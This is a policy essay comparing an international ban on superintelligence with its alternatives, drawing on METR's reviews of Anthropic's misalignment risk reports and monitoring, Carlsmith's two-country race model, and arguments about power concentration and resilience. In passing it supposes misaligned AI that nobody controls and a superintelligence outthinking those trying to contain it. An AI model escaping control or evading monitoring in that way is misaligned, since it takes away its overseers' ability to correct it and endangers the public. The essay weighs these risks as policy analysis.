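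Little money was at stake in the whaling ban, which sceptics cite as a warning about permanent bans. In 2018 Mexico's delegate described the consumption of whale meat as small and declining, and most governments lost nothing by voting for catch limits of zero. Some of the world's richest companies would lobby to end an AI ban from the first day, and many governments would want the economic growth. An AI ban is therefore more likely to end too early than the history of whaling suggests.

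## Whether distrust counts more against a ban or against the alternatives

If governments never agreed on a ban or ended one early, AI executives, or the officials who might take over from them, would decide how to develop superintelligence. They can be incompetent or self-interested too. Distrust of a ban's inspectors is therefore a good reason to reject the ban only if the people in charge without one would do less harm.

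### Control by one to ten people

Scher and colleagues think the race to superintelligence is more likely than a ban to end in tyranny. They expect a private company to build it, perhaps with government agencies, and with very little public oversight. If the system did what its makers wanted, it could give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power. "Perhaps 1-10 individuals" would then be in control, and few mechanisms would prevent them from keeping that control permanently.

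Scher and colleagues give no source or calculation for that number. It could plausibly count the people who can give orders at an AI company, such as the chief executive and a few senior colleagues. But others could limit what they do. Engineers could refuse to cooperate, a rival company might have a similar system within weeks, and the government could intervene, as the US government did when it used export controls on Anthropic's models. A government takeover might not put many more people in charge, since a president and a few security officials could also be fewer than ten people. Rivals would be a better check, unless a lead of a few weeks was enough to shut them out, and nobody knows whether it would be.

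The MIRI agreement would also give a lot of power to very few people, mainly the leaders of two countries. But those leaders could only stop others from training models. They wouldn't have a superintelligence to do the work of soldiers, police and civil servants, whose cooperation every dictator so far has needed. This difference in what the people in charge could do supports Scher and colleagues' argument better than their number does.

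Their argument should worry optimists about AI safety more than pessimists, because a few people can rule through a superintelligence only if it obeys them. Someone who thinks 80% of unregulated races would end with an AI that nobody controls must think that at most 20% could end in rule by a handful of people. For someone who puts the first figure at 10%, the second could be as high as 90%. Optimists are usually the least keen on a ban, so the argument is aimed at the right audience, though they could also respond by asking for better oversight of AI companies.

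### What outside reviewers found at Anthropic

Some of the best public evidence on how AI companies govern themselves concerns Anthropic, whose *Risk Report* (2026) assesses the dangers of its own models. According to a blog post, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), the company raised its risk rating for harm from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". It also disclosed an eleven-month gap in one of its automated safety filters that it had previously missed.

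Three METR researchers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), examined the rating in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. On balance, they thought Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They considered Anthropic's evidence much too weak to rule out misalignment with confidence, and they doubted that its methods would reveal a higher risk. They also thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had left out of the public version.

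The three relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and called their own review "relatively lightweight". Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted it but did neither. METR had much wider access for a second review, in November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. An earlier review by METR (2026) had found that Anthropic's February report didn't adequately support its conclusion that this kind of risk was very low.

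Readers can't fully check METR's work either. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions and described the important ones in general terms.

A company deserves some credit for letting critics in and allowing them to publish unwelcome conclusions. But the main reason the risk is low will weaken as models improve, and Anthropic could still go ahead if a reviewer objected. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a complaint by Nathan Calvin of Encode that the third version of Anthropic's safety policy dropped the company's unilateral commitments to slow or stop when it can't give enough assurance about risk. Dario Amodei defended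 the change as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, such as delaying its Mythos model and refusing to sell to Chinese companies. OpenAI stopped work twice in 2026, but decided for itself when to start again.

These findings count against leaving decisions to the companies, but they don't show that international officials would judge models better, since officials would have the same unreliable tests. Under a simple ban, however, inspectors would mostly need to know how much computation a laboratory had used, which is much easier to measure than a model's safety.

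### A joint project that must keep saying no

Governments could forbid private development of superintelligence and build it together in one international laboratory. Yudkowsky and Soares reject this idea in *Why not use international cooperation to build AI safely*. Their main objection is technical. They think nobody knows how to build superintelligence safely, and a committee of alchemists can't make gold any more than one alchemist can. They add that the laboratory would need a ban everywhere else to give it time to work.

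They also doubt the officials who would be in charge. The laboratory's researchers would keep proposing more powerful systems and promising wealth and a cure for cancer in return. Somebody would have to refuse thousands of proposals over several decades without one fatal exception. Yudkowsky and Soares fear the job would go to a person who thinks that approving research is part of it, or who doesn't want to look obstructive. If institutions are as weak as critics of a ban believe, that weakness is a reason to forbid the work altogether.

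Suppose researchers submit 100 dangerous proposals a year for 20 years, and officials wrongly approve one in 1,000. The chance of at least one wrong approval is about 86%. If every mistake is fatal, the project is a terrible idea. If one mistake in 100 is fatal, because staff usually notice the problem and shut the system down, the chance of disaster falls to about 2%. So the argument depends heavily on how often people could recover from a mistake, and Yudkowsky and Soares are very pessimistic about that.

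Yudkowsky and Soares's historical evidence is weaker. They suggest, half-jokingly, that people can't bear a fourth delay. Operators at Chernobyl had attempted their safety test in 1982, 1984 and 1985 before the disastrous attempt in 1986, and NASA launched the space shuttle Challenger in January 1986 after three postponements within a few days. But NASA had postponed its previous shuttle flight, by Columbia, more than three times that winter, and Columbia returned safely. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they know less about institutions than about AI.

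Officials can hold out against pressure for a long time, though many won't. Frances Kelsey, of the US Food and Drug Administration, declined to approve the sedative thalidomide from 1960 until its maker withdrew the application in 1962, after doctors in Europe had linked the drug to severe birth defects. Dozens of other countries had allowed its sale.

Kelsey didn't have to produce any drugs. The people in charge at Chernobyl and NASA had to run a reactor and launch shuttles, so each delay counted as their own failure. Yandle's account of regulators suggests that an inspector who only approves or refuses is more likely to be too cautious. A joint project could therefore reduce the danger by giving the final decision to a separate office whose staff gain nothing from the research. That office would still face pressure from every government that had paid for the laboratory.

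A prohibition wouldn't remove this pressure. Inspectors under the MIRI agreement would have to judge smaller training runs and requests for medical exceptions, and for decades presidents would hear that lifting the ban could cure cancer. But refusing is easier when the rule is a numerical limit and the applicant has exceeded it. An official who refuses the joint laboratory has to explain why this experiment is too dangerous, often to people who understand it better.

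### Carlsmith's race between two countries

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic, supports having the ability to stop AI development but worries about who would control that ability. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) gives his personal views, not the company's. He wants governments to start "building the brakes" so they can slow AI development if they get stronger evidence of danger. He thinks even a pause of a few years could be very valuable.

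Carlsmith uses a simple example to show why two rival countries might not race to superintelligence, although many people assume they would race whatever they agreed. In the example, one country thinks the risk of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first and 60% if its rival does, because it trusts its own safety work more. If neither rushes, the risk falls to 10%. These numbers are only illustrative.

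If the rival is rushing, the country has good reason to rush too, since rushing lowers the risk from 60% to 50% and it would rather win. But if the rival is waiting, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, so the country should wait too unless it cares enormously about winning. Both racing and waiting can therefore be stable, and each government's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. A government that insists its rival will cheat may help cause a race.

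The example also gives a rough idea of how much trust a ban needs. A government that cared only about avoiding extinction should wait if it thought there was more than a 20% chance that its rival would wait too. At exactly 20%, the risk from waiting is 0.2 × 10% plus 0.8 × 60%, or 50%, the same as the risk from rushing.

The government would need more confidence if it also disliked living under its rival. Suppose it values a surviving world led by its rival half as much as one it leads itself, and a shared world three-quarters as much. It should wait only if it thinks its rival is at least 63% likely to wait too. If it thinks life under the rival would be as bad as extinction, and values a shared world at half, it should rush even when it's certain that the rival is waiting, so inspections wouldn't help with that kind of distrust.

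Carlsmith accepts that the example can fail. A government that doesn't believe in the danger may race whatever others do, and wouldn't want an agreement. The 10% figure also assumes that waiting leads to real progress on safety.

### How international restraint concentrates power

Carlsmith is much less worried about regulation within one country. The Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without building any, and several manufacturers can still compete. An AI regulator could likewise approve or refuse each company's next step without controlling any powerful AI. He would make it illegal for a company to proceed until a neutral third party had certified that it met clear safety standards.

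He doubts that this arrangement would work between hostile governments. Suppose an American company wants permission for its next model. To show the model is safe, the company may have to reveal its most valuable methods, and the American government will assume any Chinese member of the review panel would pass them on. China's government would have the same fear about American reviewers. Each government would also suspect the other of running a secret project that could use whatever leaked.

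Governments could avoid the problem by pooling their secrets in one project, or one country could become strong enough to impose its rules on the others. Either would leave fewer people in control of the most advanced AI. Carlsmith is especially wary of plans in which one country or coalition, even a democratic one, uses AI to gain military dominance and then enforces restraint. He also warns that a badly designed pause could let authoritarian countries catch up with democratic ones or obtain their methods.

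A ban that approved no new frontier models, such as MIRI's, would largely avoid these reviews, and in this respect it would concentrate power less than a more flexible system. But Carlsmith thinks governments would be less likely to accept a halt with no way to approve further work. He also wants the time gained by a halt to go towards making AI safe, with AI systems doing much of the research. That research would itself need supervision and a lot of computing. He expects limits on computing to hold for at least a few years but doubts that anyone could sustain a halt for decades, mainly because better algorithms are hard to police.

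Carlsmith suggests limiting abuse by splitting oversight between independent bodies, setting expiry dates and requiring transparency. He agrees with Scher and colleagues that unrestrained development could concentrate power too. A pause might give countries time to strengthen their checks and balances, and even a government that doesn't fear misaligned AI might join to stop a rival from seizing military supremacy. But he points out that the distribution of power could easily get worse during a pause, whereas researchers are unlikely to forget what they've learned about safety. He doesn't try to calculate the overall effect, which he thinks could be positive or negative for some kinds of restraint.

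### Comparing the risks with and without a ban

A simple sum can show what the disagreement depends on. It adds the probability that superintelligence kills or permanently disempowers humanity to the weighted probability of a permanent human tyranny, where the weight reflects how bad the tyranny would be by comparison. Both sets of figures below are invented and use a weight of 0.5, which counts tyranny as half as bad as the AI catastrophe.

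| | First set, no ban | First set, ban | Second set, no ban | Second set, ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI catastrophe | 30% | 15% | 4% | 3% |
| Permanent tyranny | 10% | 14% | 5% | 15% |
| Weighted total | 35 | 22 | 6.5 | 10.5 |

The ban makes tyranny more likely in both sets, but it comes out ahead whenever the fall in catastrophe risk is greater than half the rise in tyranny risk. It therefore wins in the first set, where a fall of 15 points easily outweighs 2, and loses in the second, where a fall of 1 point doesn't outweigh 5.

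The two sets give different results because their figures for catastrophe differ. If they swapped their figures for tyranny, the ban would still win in the first set and lose in the second. If they swapped their figures for catastrophe, both results would change. The weight given to tyranny matters less. In the first set, tyranny would have to be nearly four times as bad as extinction for the ban to lose. In the second, it would have to be less than a tenth as bad for the ban to win.

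How much a ban lowers the risk of catastrophe depends on how dangerous superintelligence is and how well the ban works. Under the first set of assumptions, a rather poor ban would be worthwhile, because it would only have to remove about 7% of the danger, but cutting the risk from 30% to 29% would not be enough. Under the second set, even a ban with perfect inspectors would not be worthwhile, because it could remove only 4 points of catastrophe risk and the extra tyranny would count for 5.

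Distrust of inspectors therefore matters a lot to people who think the danger is small, or who expect a ban to achieve almost nothing or make things worse. It matters less to people who think the danger is large and expect a ban to help even modestly. Distrust of AI companies strengthens the case for a ban, because it raises the estimated risk of going without one. METR's findings are a reason to be less confident in very low estimates of that risk, though METR reviewed models far weaker than a superintelligence.

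Scher and colleagues would object to both sets because they expect a ban to make tyranny less likely. If they're right and the ban also reduces the danger from AI, the ban is the better choice however the two risks are weighted. Belrose and Barnett would object that 15% is too low for a ban lasting decades.

The sum also leaves out the harm from delay. Carlsmith puts the average person's risk of dying at about 0.75% a year, and the risk of a non-AI catastrophe that destroys humanity's future at about 0.1% a year. Safe superintelligence might greatly reduce both. On his figures, a further year of delay is worthwhile if it lowers the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage points, depending on how much weight we give future generations.

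If the ban in the first set lasted 20 years, its 15-point benefit would average 0.75 points a year. That is well worth the delay for humanity's future, while for people alive today the benefit and harm roughly balance. In the second set, the benefit would average 0.05 points a year, too little to justify the delay by either measure. Carlsmith uses this reasoning to criticise supporters who want formal proof of safety before lifting a ban. Most of the benefit may come in the first few years, after which a long wait for certainty could do more harm than good.

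### Putting institutional reform and resilience first

Some researchers would rather put political effort into making society harder to damage. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but they think people and organisations will adapt more slowly and that this will set the pace of change. Two of them had already argued in *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) for treating AI more like electricity or the internet than like a separate species.

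Kapoor and colleagues think existing institutions are an important source of stability but need serious reform. For example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years, so they would ask how to make the trials faster and more efficient. They accept that slowing AI can provide valuable time, but oppose preserving the status quo for its own sake. They criticise resistance to self-driving cars, which they say are safer than human drivers.

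Kapoor and colleagues call resilience the most neglected defence against AI. It could include faster vaccine production, water systems that staff can run by hand, and secure backups at hospitals and banks. None of these requires a global inspectorate, and one incompetent hospital wouldn't undo the work of the others. Kapoor and colleagues expect very capable models to remain widely available, so they don't want to depend on keeping them from people who would misuse them. This plan is attractive to anyone who distrusts both AI companies and governments.

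Scher and colleagues reply that some attacks, possibly including those with biological weapons, may always be cheaper than the defence against them. Even where defenders eventually win, attackers may be able to do enormous damage first. A superintelligence might also invent weapons or methods of manipulation that nobody had prepared for. If it could outthink everyone trying to contain it, backups and vaccines probably wouldn't protect people for long.

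Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, but they think most tests of this use tasks whose results are easy to check. When they had leading AI agents attempt open-ended research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers. They plan to repeat the test with newer models. If those models pass, the case for relying mainly on resilience will weaken, because society might have much less time to adapt.

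Governments can work on resilience without giving up on a ban. Better defences would reduce the harm from a hidden project that produced something short of superintelligence, and from the models that people could still legally run. Meanwhile, a government could start building Carlsmith's brakes by registering chips and training inspectors under its own courts and legislature, without yet agreeing to stop anything.
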